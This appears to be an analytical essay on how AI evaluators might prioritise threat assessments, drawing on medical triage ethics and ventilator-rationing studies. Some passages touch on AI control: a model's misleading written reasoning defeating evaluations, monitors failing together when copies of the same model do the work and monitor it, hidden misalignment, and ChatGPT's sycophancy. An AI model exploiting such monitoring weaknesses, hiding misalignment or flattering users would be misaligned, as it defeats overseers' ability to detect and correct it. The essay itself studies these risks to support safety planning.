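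To test how much New South Wales's own guesses affected its ranking, Brazill-Boast and colleagues ran 10,500 simulations, varying each input within a plausible range. On average, the 95% interval for a project's rank was 60 places wide, though it was narrower near the top and bottom of the list. The agency therefore sorted the projects into five broad bands instead of relying on exact ranks.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for rare and severe AI risks. Assessors should estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them. This is better than refusing to estimate, because a team without numbers still has to decide how to spend 70 weeks and will rely on guesses that nobody can check.

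Broad bands don't solve the problem of intelligent opponents. SecurityInfoWatch quotes Cox and colleagues as warning that fixed probabilities can be misleading when attackers adapt to defenses. If evaluators announced that they would skip a particular kind of misuse, its *p* might rise. Cox and colleagues suggest predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defense before choosing one. For evaluators, that could mean keeping some test plans secret or changing them without notice, though both would make their choices harder for outsiders to review.

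### Tiny chances of vast losses

Suppose someone proposes a fifth threat, with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 10 billion. Its expected loss is 10,000, or 20 times that of hidden misalignment. Even if an assessment had only a 5% chance of detecting the threat, and people could then avert only a tenth of the loss, the assessment would avert an expected loss of 50. If it took 40 weeks, its index would be 1.25, higher than for any threat on the original list. Anyone who can imagine a large enough loss could claim the team's time this way.

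The formula provides some protection. When a threat is this speculative, evaluators seldom know what to look for or what to do if they find it, so *d* and *m* should usually be very small. If both were 1%, the harm averted would be only 1, and the index would fall to 0.025. Assessing the threat also can't take more than the 40 weeks allotted to it, although several such threats could easily use up the whole budget.

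This protection fails if *L* can grow without limit, since a larger *L* can make up for any small *d* and *m*. Counting only people now alive puts a ceiling on *L*, but the ceiling is far higher for evaluators who also count future generations. At some point a strict utilitarian has to either act on the estimates or distrust them. Distrust seems reasonable when nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, because that difference alone changes the index a thousandfold. A team could limit the share of its time that goes to threats with no such evidence. This departs from the utilitarian rule, but little is lost if the estimates are mostly noise.

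The objection has less force against the threats that developers already track, because experts don't consider their probability tiny. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safety measures in place. The survey paper also cites an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. These figures may be too high, but anyone who rejects them has to dispute the evidence and can't dismiss the threats just because the chances are small.

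### Threats that share causes

The index treats each assessment separately, but assessments often overlap. Testing for cyberattacks and for bioweapon help may both require evaluators to get past the model's safeguards and find out the most it can do. Suppose this shared work takes 10 weeks. The two assessments together then take 50 weeks instead of 60 and avert 70.5, which gives the pair an index of 1.41.

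This matters most when the pair competes with another strong candidate. With the better test for hidden misalignment, a team ranking threats one at a time would start with hidden misalignment and avert 87. It would avert 95.5 if it started with the pair, even though each of those two threats ranks lower on its own, and then spent the remaining 20 weeks on hidden misalignment.

Cox (2009) argues more generally, in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, that working down a priority list does not produce the best set of projects when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. Planners do better to compare whole portfolios, as investors do. For example, several AI assessments might all rely on reading the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning is misleading, they could all miss a danger at once. If missing several threats at once would be worse than missing them at different times,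 it makes sense to include some tests that don't depend on the reasoning, even if they have a slightly lower index.

According to *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, managing a process that endangers many species can be more cost-effective than managing each species separately. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be securing its model weights, which would protect against every kind of misuse by a thief. A team with four threats can compare the possible combinations by hand, but a team with 40 would need to use software, or start from the index and look for groups of assessments that share work.

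### When the decision-maker has other goals

The developer usually has to act on what an assessment finds. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris describes how a developer might decide what to do. In this model, the developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, roughly the benefit it gets from deploying its AI, in exchange for safety. Suppose it accepts a 5% slowdown in its work, and monitoring its AI already slows the work by 4%. Someone who wants more safety can invent monitoring that slows the work less, which leaves room for another safety measure, or persuade the developer to accept a larger slowdown.

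Shlegeris thinks the model works in two situations. In the first, the rushed reasonable developer from his earlier essay shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values, and is only short of time. In the second, political will is limited. The developer cares less about the risks, but people who care more have some influence over it, for instance because they are valuable employees who could quit. If the developer will make concessions up to a fixed cost and lets these people choose them, they will ask for the measures that add the most safety within that limit. In both situations, effort goes where it averts the most harm per unit of cost, so a priority index is useful.

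The model fails when the developer is responding to people with different beliefs or priorities. If it wants to calm employees who haven't thought much about the risks, it will choose whatever calms them with the least effort. If it needs a favorable report from outside assessors, they have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience, and the developer will do the same. Regulators have to specify measures in advance, choose ones they can verify, and get them adopted despite lobbying. In each case, a visible but weak measure may be chosen over an effective one that is hard to explain.

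In theory, a law capping the yearly risk of an AI takeover would restore the incentive to choose efficient measures. Shlegeris doubts it would work. He expects companies to impose risks of about 10% or 20% a year, and thinks governments that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a cap. If a company showed it was under a legal limit, he would distrust the risk assessment.

A developer's reluctance to act lowers *m* in the priority index. Suppose the developer would do little about a finding on bioweapons, so that *m* falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The original plan would then avert only 36.26. Moving the team's 40 weeks from bioweapon help to hidden misalignment would raise the total only to 38.26. Persuading the developer to commit in advance to acting on the finding would restore the full 76.26, a gain 20 times as large as the gain from moving the weeks.

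This fits Shlegeris's advice for such cases, which is to judge a proposal partly by its political feasibility. That depends on how much it demands of the developer, who supports it, how easy it is to explain and whether outsiders can check it. He also favors techniques that still work when a company adopts them without much sincerity. He is now less enthusiastic about relying on a few concerned employees using undemanding measures, and more interested in getting companies to make larger sacrifices.

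A decision-maker with other goals can also misuse the ranking. *Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation* argues that when conservationists endorse triage, opponents can say that any species may be left to go extinct where that suits land developers. An AI company could similarly cite a low priority index as proof that a threat is unimportant, when the index is in fact low because the test is poor or the company is unwilling to act. Evaluators can make this harder by publishing each threat's expected loss beside its index. In the example, readers would then see that the lowest-ranked threat has the largest expected loss.

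## Should every threat and every exposed group get a share?

A team that ranks threats by the harm it can avert per week of work may never reach the bottom of its list. In the 70-week example, hidden misalignment got no time. Egalitarian rules would prevent this by treating claims equally. They appeal to many people in medicine because a patient who misses out has as much to lose as one who doesn't. In AI assessment, it is less clear whose claims should be treated equally.

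Assessment time is owed to the people at risk rather than to the threats, and one person can face several threats. Biased screening harms job applicants, while a biological weapon could kill anyone, including job applicants. Giving each threat the same number of weeks would therefore not treat people equally, and the allocation would depend on how the threats were listed. A team that split biased screening into bias by age and bias by accent could double the time spent on it, though no more people would be at risk.

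People can also disagree about what someone has a claim to. Piller uses age as an example in *Treating Broome Fairly*. If everyone has a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to a scarce treatment than an old one. If everyone has a claim only to medical attention, their claims are equal. Likewise, someone exposed to an AI threat might have a claim to be safe, or only a claim to have the danger investigated. Spending ten weeks on a test that rarely finds anything would satisfy a claim to attention but do little to make anyone safer.

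### Equal chances

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) argues for equal chances. He imagines having a drug that could save either one dying person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance, and he would do the same with fifty people against one. He asks for whom five deaths would be worse than one, since he thinks losses to different people do not add up to a loss that anybody suffers. Each of the five would lose his own life, and the deaths of the other four would not make that loss any greater for him.

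Few people can accept a coin flip between fifty and one, and Taurek leaves room for exceptions. He describes a coast guard captain who can sail to a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or to a handful of people at the south end. The islanders might have agreed in advance that their ship should save the larger number. If no one knew where they would be during an eruption, this policy gave everyone the best chance, and the captain should follow it. But if a minority live permanently in the south, they know the policy will work against them. Taurek thinks they could reasonably demand a fairer policy or ask to pay less toward the ship.

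*Save the Five* uses a similar situation to argue against Taurek. Suppose a die roll has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a bigger one, and the rescuer doesn't know who is where. Sending the ship to the bigger island gives each person a five-in-six chance of rescue instead of one in six. The rescuer could reach this decision by choosing the better odds for each person separately, without adding up lives. So anyone who accepts that we should improve a person's chances when it affects nobody else has a strong reason to save the five. The paper argues that Taurek's view fails even for the rescues of strangers he had in mind.

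Many AI threats are like the island case before anyone knows where they will be. Nobody knows who would die in an engineered pandemic, so almost everyone has reason to agree in advance to the plan that prevents the most harm. Job applicants facing a biased model are more like the people in the south, because they already know they are exposed. A plan that skips their threat offers them less than it offers everyone else.

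John Broome, another philosopher, gives fairness a more limited role. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that utilitarianism can't adequately explain why choosing at random sometimes seems fair. His own theory, as Piller explains it, is that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to one dose of a drug, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair, though wasteful. A lottery is less fair, because only one of them gets the drug, but it is fairer than handing it to one of them directly. Broome thinks other benefits can outweigh fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, concludes that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway.

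Brad Hooker objects to the idea that weaker claims deserve a chance in proportion to their strength. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. Giving him even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it seems an absurd risk. Piller replies that Broome's theory recommends a lottery when claims are nearly equal, but not when they are this unequal, because a win for the weaker claim would be very unfair. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* makes the related point that a coin toss may be worth more than the one extra life when the choice is between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001.

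For evaluators, this supports lotteries only between nearly tied threats. Bioweapon help and cyberattack have almost the same priority index in the example, so a team with time for only one could reasonably draw lots. Hidden misalignment has a far lower index, so assessing it would need some other justification.

### The worst off and the queue

Other egalitarian rules give priority to whoever is worst off. In triage, according to *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, this means first treating the patients who are most seriously ill or most susceptible to disease. Supporters argue that help matters more to people who have less. Critics usually object that this approach can save fewer people, since the sickest patients often need the most care and may die anyway. *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (2020) describes an earlier comparison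 of four rationing rules, in which treating the least serious cases first was the most efficient, but random selection was fairer and balanced efficiency and ethics better.

Defenders of the worst off can reply that how much is lost by putting them first depends on how severe the shortage is. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models a planner who divides ventilators between two groups. One group is worse off, but treating the other is more efficient. When there are nearly enough ventilators, the planner should put the worse-off group first, because almost everyone gets treated whichever group comes first. As ventilators become scarcer, the planner shifts toward efficiency.

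In AI assessment, it is often hard to say who is worst off. A job applicant may face a likely but modest loss, while everyone faces a small chance of a catastrophic one. Evaluators can't give priority to the worst off until someone decides whether to compare people by the likelihood of harm, its severity or their existing disadvantage.

A queue avoids such judgments. Some triage policies treat "first come, first served" as egalitarian because anyone can join and staff can't play favorites, but people with cars, free time and attentive doctors tend to arrive first. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) considered a queue for a scarce COVID-19 drug and rejected it because it would probably have worsened existing disparities. A queue is quick, which matters when patients are arriving by the minute. Speed matters less to evaluators, who usually have at least a few days to compare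 threats. For them, a queue would mean assessing threats in the order people first noticed them. A developer that kept testing for the threats on its original list only because it already had the tests would be using a queue without meaning to.

### Reserved shares

Planners can also divide the supply into parts and use a different rule for each. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2024) describes a problem that this could have solved. Task forces in New York and Minnesota wanted their ventilator rules to save the most lives, but also to favor health workers, who could go on to save others. Both considered giving these workers extra points but dropped the idea because they feared that in a severe shortage the workers would get every ventilator, leaving none for the rest of the community, including children. With a reserve, they could have given essential workers priority for some of the ventilators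 and allocated the rest purely by patients' medical scores.

*Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2024) developed a general theory of such reserves. States did not adopt them for ventilators, but several used them for vaccines. In March 2021, California set aside 40% of its doses for the hardest-hit and most vulnerable quarter of its communities, and 20% for each of the other quarters.

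One objection is that the theory provides no rule for how large a reserve should be. Tennessee set aside 10% of its vaccines for vulnerable counties in October 2020 and cut this to 5% in December. The choice is partly political, but people can see and debate a percentage more easily than weights inside a scoring formula.

How a reserve works matters as much as its size. In February 2021, Connecticut reserved 10% of its vaccines for vulnerable communities, on top of whatever they received from the general supply. In March it announced a guaranteed minimum of 25% instead. If these communities receive a fifth of the general supply, the 10% reserve gives them 28% of all vaccines (10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%), while the 25% minimum gives them 25%.

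A weighted lottery can favor a group without fixing its share. Lotteries have been rare in health care, though *Lottery or Triage?* mentions that Oregon used one to allocate access to Medicaid, the public insurance program. UPMC ran one after it learned in December 2021 that it would receive 450 doses of an antibody drug that helps protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. It had 10,834 patients in the group at greatest risk. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) reports that UPMC entered each patient once, or twice if the patient lived in a disadvantaged neighborhood. Patients from these neighborhoods made up 16.6% of the group and won 29.1% of the doses.

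But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, and staff could not reach 86. Similarly, reserving evaluation time for a threat that a group faces may not help the group if nobody acts on the findings.

### What a floor costs

For evaluators, a floor is a guaranteed minimum of assessment time. The team with 70 weeks could guarantee each of its four threats 10 weeks and give the remaining 30 to the threat with the highest priority index. Or it could divide the time as equally as possible, given that biased screening can use only 10 weeks. The table compares these plans with the one that averts the most harm.

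| Plan | Bioweapon help | Cyberattack | Biased screening | Hidden misalignment | Harm averted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest index first | 40 weeks | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 0 weeks | 76.26 | None |
| Floor of 10 weeks | 40 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 67.51 | About 11% |
| Equal shares | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 57.26 | About 25% |

These losses are hard to justify on grounds of fairness. Biased screening, the only one of the four threats that falls on a particular group, gets 10 weeks under every plan, so job applicants gain nothing from the floor. They also lose some protection against cyberattacks, as everyone else does. The floor moves 10 weeks to hidden misalignment, which endangers everybody. If the other three threats fall evenly on the population, the floor leaves nobody better off by the team's own estimates. It adds 8.75 to the expected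 loss, which is more than the expected loss from biased screening.

The loss from the floor also depends on the budget and, as with the ventilators, is small when there is nearly enough to go around. With 80 weeks there would be no loss, because the best plan would already give every threat at least 10 weeks. With 40 weeks the loss would be about 34%.

A guaranteed minimum for exposed groups is easier to defend than one for threats. If the team had the better test for hidden misalignment, the best plan would avert 87 but give no time to biased screening. Guaranteeing 10 weeks for job applicants would take that time from work on bioweapon help and lower the total averted by 6.24, or about 7%.

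The applicants would benefit from this floor. If they make up a tenth of the population, they give up 1.2 in protection against biological weapons and gain 5.76 in protection against bias. The rest of the population gives up 10.8. A strict utilitarian would still refuse, but someone who thinks every group should have some protection from its own danger could reasonably accept a 7% loss. The case for the floor is weaker if a regulator or another evaluator already covers that danger.

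### Present harms and possible catastrophes

Disputes about floors often turn into disputes about whether to put present harms to identifiable groups ahead of possible future catastrophes. People who would put present harms first can point out that AI is already harming someone. An applicant rejected because of a model has a complaint against the companies that built and used it, which gives them a stronger claim than someone asking a bystander for help. Evaluators can also measure this harm, propose a remedy and check whether it worked, which they can rarely do for a catastrophe that has never happened. If evaluators always put the largest possible loss first, they may never get to the people AI harms today.

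People who favor preventing catastrophes can reply that the victims of a future pandemic would lose just as much as if we knew their names today. If courts or journalists expose a biased model, the company can correct it and compensate applicants, but nobody can compensate people who die in a pandemic. A catastrophe may also come soon, since the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw a real chance of one from most AI risks within five years. It would harm many of the same people who suffer from today's AI systems.

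Both sides have to compare a certain harm to one person with a small risk to each of many people. Suppose evaluators can either save one person who will otherwise die or protect 1,000 people who each face a 1% risk of death. If the risks are independent, about ten of the 1,000 will die without protection. It would be hard to tell those ten that their claims counted for less because nobody knew in advance who they were.

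An AI catastrophe might instead kill everyone at once, with a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 die and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of deaths is still ten, but 99 times out of 100 the evaluators would have let one person die for protection that nobody needed. A utilitarian who counts expected deaths treats the two cases alike. Someone who compares losses one person at a time, as Taurek does, might save the one person in both cases, because certain death is worse than a 1% risk of it. Saving the one person seems right when the numbers are small, but it is very hard to accept when the group at risk is a whole country.

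Most people don't work through this comparison before they act. In 1986, the bioethicist A. R. Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue", which people now use for the urge to save an identifiable person in danger, even if the same money could prevent more deaths elsewhere. People can easily imagine that person's death, and refusing to help feels like abandoning them. Rescuers can also see whether they succeeded, whereas nobody can identify the people a safety test saved. Visible harm attracts effort in AI too. For instance, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches only after millions of people had encountered it in ChatGPT.

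Shepley Orr and Jonathan Wolff criticize the rule of rescue because it can produce unjust and worse results when resources are short, but they still see a place for it. Broadly, they want health authorities to decide what to fund by cost-effectiveness, and doctors to do what they can for the patients in front of them. An AI developer could divide the work similarly, using the priority index to plan most assessments and keeping a small team to respond to people its models are harming now. That team wouldn't have to show that each case was more important than bioweapons testing, and a fixed budget would keep it from taking over the safety program whenever a case reached the news.

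### Reasons to spread effort that don't depend on fairness

A utilitarian may also want to spread effort widely. The 70-week example assumed that half an assessment averts half as much harm as a full one, but evaluators often find the most obvious problems early. Suppose the harm averted grows with the square root of the time spent, so that a quarter of an assessment achieves half the benefit. The best plan would still complete the bioweapon and cyberattack assessments, but it would split the last 10 weeks almost evenly between biased screening and hidden misalignment. A floor of 10 weeks for every threat would reduce the harm averted by only about 4%. But if evaluators need 30 weeks to build a test before it produces any results, a 10-week share achieves nothing.

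A short look at a neglected threat can also show whether the team has ranked it correctly. Suppose the 5% probability of hidden misalignment reflects a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 50% and a nine-in-ten chance that it is zero. If 10 weeks of work would reveal which is right, the team should do that work first. If the figure is 50%, the team can spend most of its remaining time on hidden misalignment and avert 162. If it is zero, the team can complete the bioweapon and cyberattack assessments and avert 70.5. On average, this plan averts 79.65, more than the 76.26 from the original plan.

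This scenario is optimistic, because the team's existing test detects only a tenth of real cases. The 10 weeks would have to settle the question about half the time to be worth spending. If they do, the team has a good reason to investigate hidden misalignment, but no reason to give every other threat 10 weeks too.

Another argument for breadth is that many safety plans fail if any one of their conditions fails. A plan might require that a developer can detect misalignment, that its staff act on warnings and that nobody steals the model. If a plan has eight independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, it has only a 43% chance of working. Making one condition certain would raise that to just 48%. Evaluators should therefore check all the conditions, since one they overlook could make the plan fail even if the others hold.

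But they should not necessarily give each condition equal time. Suppose seven conditions each have a 90% chance of holding and one has a 50% chance, so the plan has a 24% chance of working. Raising the weak condition to 60% would increase this to 29%, while making one of the strong conditions certain would increase it to only 27%.

Safeguards that can replace one another are better still. If three independent safeguards each have a 50% chance of working, and any one of them would be enough, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. Google's April 2025 safety plan includes some of this redundancy, because the company aims both to prevent its models from pursuing misaligned goals and to limit the harm if they do. Redundancy helps less if the safeguards are likely to fail together, for example because a developer uses copies of the same model to do the work and to monitor it. Evaluators with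 little time could look for such shared weaknesses before testing each safeguard separately.

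## How much does ranking gain over a lottery?

A lottery gives patients with equal claims an equal chance, but it doesn't use what doctors know about who is likely to survive. How much better a ranking does depends on how well doctors can predict survival. Simulations with real patient records suggest that the usual ranking rules predict it rather poorly.

### Six rules for ventilators

*Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*, by Jonathan Herington and colleagues (2024), uses records of 3,707 admissions in which adults went on a ventilator in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. Of these patients, 72.57% survived to leave the hospital. There was no rationing, so the researchers knew what would have happened to any patient who got a ventilator under a rationing rule.

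They simulated a shortage with one bed for every two patients. In each round, they drew 20 patients at random, split them into ten pairs and gave the bed in each pair to the patient with higher priority. They assumed that this patient had the same outcome as in real life and that the other one died. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of six rules, breaking ties by lottery. Four of the rules use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which measures organ dysfunction from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients.

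| Rule | Who gets the bed | Survival | Lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | The patient in the younger ten-year band | 39.2% | 29.1 |
| Colorado (2020) | The patient with fewer points for SOFA score, other illnesses and age | 38.9% | 26.3 |
| SOFA alone | The patient with the lower score | 38.0% | 16.6 |
| New York (2015) | The patient in the better of three SOFA tiers | 37.6% | 13.1 |
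| Maryland (2021) | The patient with fewer points for SOFA score and severe other illness | 37.1% | 8.5 |
| Lottery | Either, by chance | 36.3% | 0 |

If 100,000 people needed ventilators in a shortage like this, allocating them by age band would save about 2,900 more people than a lottery. Age bands also saved the most life-years, 3,419 per thousand patients compared with 409 under New York's rule. But the legal status of rules that discriminate by age is uncertain, and the best rule that ignored age saved just over half as many extra lives.

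### The most a perfect ranking could save

Herington and colleagues don't estimate how many lives a perfect ranking would save, but we can calculate it from their survival rate. A thousand patients make 500 random pairs. If each patient has a 72.57% chance of surviving with a ventilator, the pairs divide as follows.

- Both patients would survive in 0.7257², or 52.7%, of pairs. That is about 263 pairs.
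- Neither would survive in 0.2743², or 7.5%. That is about 38 pairs.
- Exactly one would survive in 2 × 0.7257 × 0.2743, or 39.8%. That is about 199 pairs.

The choice of patient affects the number of survivors only in the 199 pairs with one potential survivor. A lottery gives that person the bed half the time, saving about 99.5 of the 199. Perfect foresight would save all 199, so a ranking can add at most about 100 lives per thousand patients over a lottery. Age bands achieved 29% of that gain, SOFA alone 17% and Maryland's rule less than 9%.

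The same reasoning shows how accurate each rule was. If *q* is the share of the 199 pairs in which the potential survivor gets the bed, then

lives gained per 1,000 patients = 199 × (*q* − ½)

This gives a *q* of about 65% for age bands, 63% for Colorado's rule, 58% for SOFA alone, 57% for New York's rule and 54% for Maryland's, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

No real rule could reach the ceiling, because some deaths depend on events after triage. The ceiling also depends on comparing patients in pairs. Someone with perfect foresight who could choose among all 1,000 patients would give the 500 beds to 500 survivors, 137 more than a lottery would save. Real rules might also do better with more patients to choose from, so the simulation may understate what they can gain.

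Wide tiers explain much of New York's poor result. About 86% of the patients had a SOFA score of 7 or less and so were in the top tier. Judging by the survival rates in each tier, about 70% of the pairs where the choice mattered had both patients in the same tier and were settled by lottery. When the patients were in different tiers, the one in the better tier was the potential survivor about 72% of the time. A planner may want wide tiers so that doctors treat similar patients alike, but wide tiers leave most of the decisions to chance.

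Ranking also gains less when the shortage is mild. With nine beds for every ten patients, ranking by age band saved only about 5 more lives per thousand than a lottery. Herington and colleagues suggest that simplicity, transparency and public acceptance may then matter more than the choice of rule.

The study covers a single hospital system, and patients in a real surge would be somewhat different. It also leaves out reallocation, which most protocols allow. The margins of error on lives saved are very narrow, mostly because the study ran so many simulations, and they don't show whether the rules would perform the same way in another city.

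### Who the extra survivors were

The rules that saved more lives tended to spread the gains less evenly between racial groups. Per thousand patients in each group, New York's rule saved 16 more Black patients, 11 more Hispanic patients and 14 more White patients than a lottery. Ranking by age band saved 102, 144 and 4 more, respectively. Black and Hispanic patients in Rochester were younger, with average ages of 56 and 53, compared with 64 for White patients.

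This inequality is the opposite of the racial bias that other studies have found in SOFA-based rules. Herington and colleagues suspect this is partly because poorer Black and Hispanic patients may have gone to other hospitals.

They call the choice of New York's rule "levelling down", meaning it keeps the groups equal by denying some of them large gains while barely helping the others. This is a fair description if the alternative is SOFA alone, which would save 25 more Black patients and 34 more Hispanic patients per thousand, and about one fewer White patient per thousand. The description fits less well if the alternative is age bands, which would save about nine fewer White patients per thousand, a loss that a planner who switched to them would have to defend.

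### When a ranking may be worse than chance

A rule that is right less than half the time does worse than a lottery, and New York's ventilator rule may do so when doctors use it to reallocate machines. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applied the rule to 674 patients who were on ventilators at one hospital system during a 15-day peak in spring 2020. In the simulation, about 164 patients lost their ventilator or never got one. In reality they all had ventilators, and 44.4% survived, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who would have received the reallocated machines.

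The difference is just short of statistical significance (*P* = .06), so it could be due to chance. But about 41% of all patients in the crisis period survived, so there is no sign that the rule chose whom to remove better than a lottery would. Nearly half of those who lost a ventilator had been on it for at least a week and had a moderate score, or a low one that wasn't improving. About 61% of these patients survived, yet the rule put them in the same category as the sickest.

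When Walsh and colleagues split that category by current SOFA score, only 25.3% of the patients who lost ventilators would otherwise have survived. However, about 24 more patients lost one, and the revised rule still needs testing on a different group of patients. Results for the original rule may also vary between hospitals. *Modeling outcomes using sequential organ failure assessment* applied criteria adapted from the original rule to 205 patients at three New York City hospitals. The criteria would have denied ventilators to 117 of them, 24% of whom survived.

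*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison, which simulates 2,365 patients from the same surge under eight strategies, including a lottery, first come, first served, and rules from New York, Maryland and Saskatchewan. Patients arrive on their real dates, and each morning the program gives out or reallocates ventilators according to the strategy. This is more realistic than random pairs that all arrive at once. The researchers ran each strategy 10,000 times but said they would publish the survival results separately, and these do not seem to be out yet.

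Even rules that all use the SOFA score can pick different people. In *Winning the Lottery*, Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues (2025) applied six US protocols to nine invented patients who needed the last three ventilators. They concluded that no two protocols gave the same result, but their table shows the Pittsburgh and Florida protocols choosing the same three patients. New York's protocol chose a man with late-stage multiple sclerosis whom Florida's excluded, and Nebraska's had no way to break a tie. A patient's chance of getting a ventilator may therefore depend on the state, though a test on nine invented patients can't show which protocol saves the most lives.

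### The same calculation for threats

Suppose a team of AI evaluators has time to assess only one of two threats, and that assessing the better choice averts *D* more harm. A coin toss captures half of *D* on average. A ranker who is right with probability *q* captures *q* × *D*, so

gain over a coin toss = (*q* − ½) × *D*

The ventilator formula is a special case in which *D* is one life and the choice comes up 199 times.

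In the earlier example with four threats, 20 weeks of work would avert 22.5 if spent on cyberattack and 5 if spent on hidden misalignment, so *D* is 17.5. A ranker who is right 75% of the time gains about 4.4 over a coin toss. Spending the same 20 weeks on bioweapon help would avert 24, only 1.5 more than cyberattack, so ranking those two threats gains less than 0.4. Ranking also uses up some of the 20 weeks. A coin toss becomes the better option after nearly five weeks of comparing cyberattack with hidden misalignment, but after less than two working days of comparing cyberattack with bioweapon help.

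With the full 70-week budget, a team that worked through its four threats in random order until time ran out would avert 48.7 on average. Ranking the threats by the priority index averts 76.26, or 57% more. Ranking them by expected loss averts only 27, which is worse than the average for random order.

Threats also differ from patients in that one threat may be a hundred times as serious as another, whereas a life counts the same in every pair. Suppose a ranker makes ten choices, nine with a *D* of 1 and one with a *D* of 100. If the ranker gets only the last one wrong, *q* is 90%, but the choices capture 9 of a possible 109. Coin tosses would capture 54.5 on average. An evaluator's accuracy on the largest threats therefore matters more than overall accuracy.

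### How well experts judge AI safety work

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured something similar to *q* for research proposals in AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored AI-written proposals, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The study then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, plus or minus about ten percentage points.

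If the preferred proposal really was the better one, the researchers would gain 0.27 × *D* over a coin toss and the model 0.10 × *D*. But these were unusually clear cases. Before discussion, researchers at all confidence levels agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion raised agreement to 68% among the strongly confident, while agreement among the others stayed close to chance. Evaluators could rank threats when they are confident and see a large gap, and draw lots otherwise.

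Baig and colleagues also analyzed why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which more time might prevent. More often, they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave (23%), or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently (21%). A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A co-author replied to another reader that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other, since the models hadn't.

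A ranker can also agree with experts who are wrong. Suppose the experts' preferences are correct 70% of the time, and a ranker is equally likely to match them whether they are correct or not. A ranker who matches 77% of their preferences is then right 61% of the time (0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 0.3), and the gain falls from 0.27 × *D* to 0.11 × *D*. For a ranker who matches 60%, the gain falls to 0.04 × *D*. Researchers with similar training may agree because they share a mistake.

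Baig and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rank threats, and such rankings are hard to score because the worst threats haven't happened. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 gave five-year estimates, so nobody can fully check them until about 2030. Developers' choices provide some indirect evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked cyberattacks very differently in 2026, and OpenAI's staff underrated the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in.

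Evaluators could begin to measure their own *q* by recording, before they assess two threats, which one they expect to produce the more serious findings. They would also have to assess some low-ranked threats, because a team that examines only the top of its list never finds out which threats it ranked too low. Choosing a few of those low-ranked threats by lottery would test the ranking more fairly than choosing the ones whose ranking the team already doubted.

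## What harm did crisis protocols do in medicine?

A ranking that does little better than a lottery fails to save some of the people it was meant to save. Critics of crisis protocols feared something worse, that the rules would further reduce care for people who already got less of it. Separating three causes of harm helps in judging whether they were right. A protocol can harm patients through its own rules, for instance by scoring some of them wrongly. A shortage harms patients under any rules. Staff who ration without declaring it, or who make one decision for a whole group of patients, can also do harm that a protocol might have prevented.

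### How often hospitals used the protocols

US states and hospitals wrote many ventilator protocols for COVID-19 but seem to have used them very rarely. Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021) write in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* that US hospitals generally did not activate them. Their own system, Yale New Haven Health, approved a protocol but never put it into effect. A network of six Boston-area hospitals did score its intensive care patients in April and May 2020, but it had enough beds and ventilators to treat everyone.

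No one seems to have published a count of the patients who lost or never got a ventilator under a formal US protocol. Almost all the evidence about the rules' harm therefore comes from applying them on paper to patients who received normal care, to estimate what the rules would have done.

State activations were more common, but many of them had little to do with ventilators. In March 2022 the Network for Public Health Law listed 13 states and the District of Columbia as having invoked crisis standards or made it easier for hospitals to use them. New York was listed because it postponed non-essential surgery, and Kansas because it suspended licensing and supervision rules for health workers and students. In Delaware and Nebraska, hospitals acted rather than the state. Colorado activated its standards for hospital staffing in November 2021 and for ambulance services in January 2022, and ended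 both on February 17.

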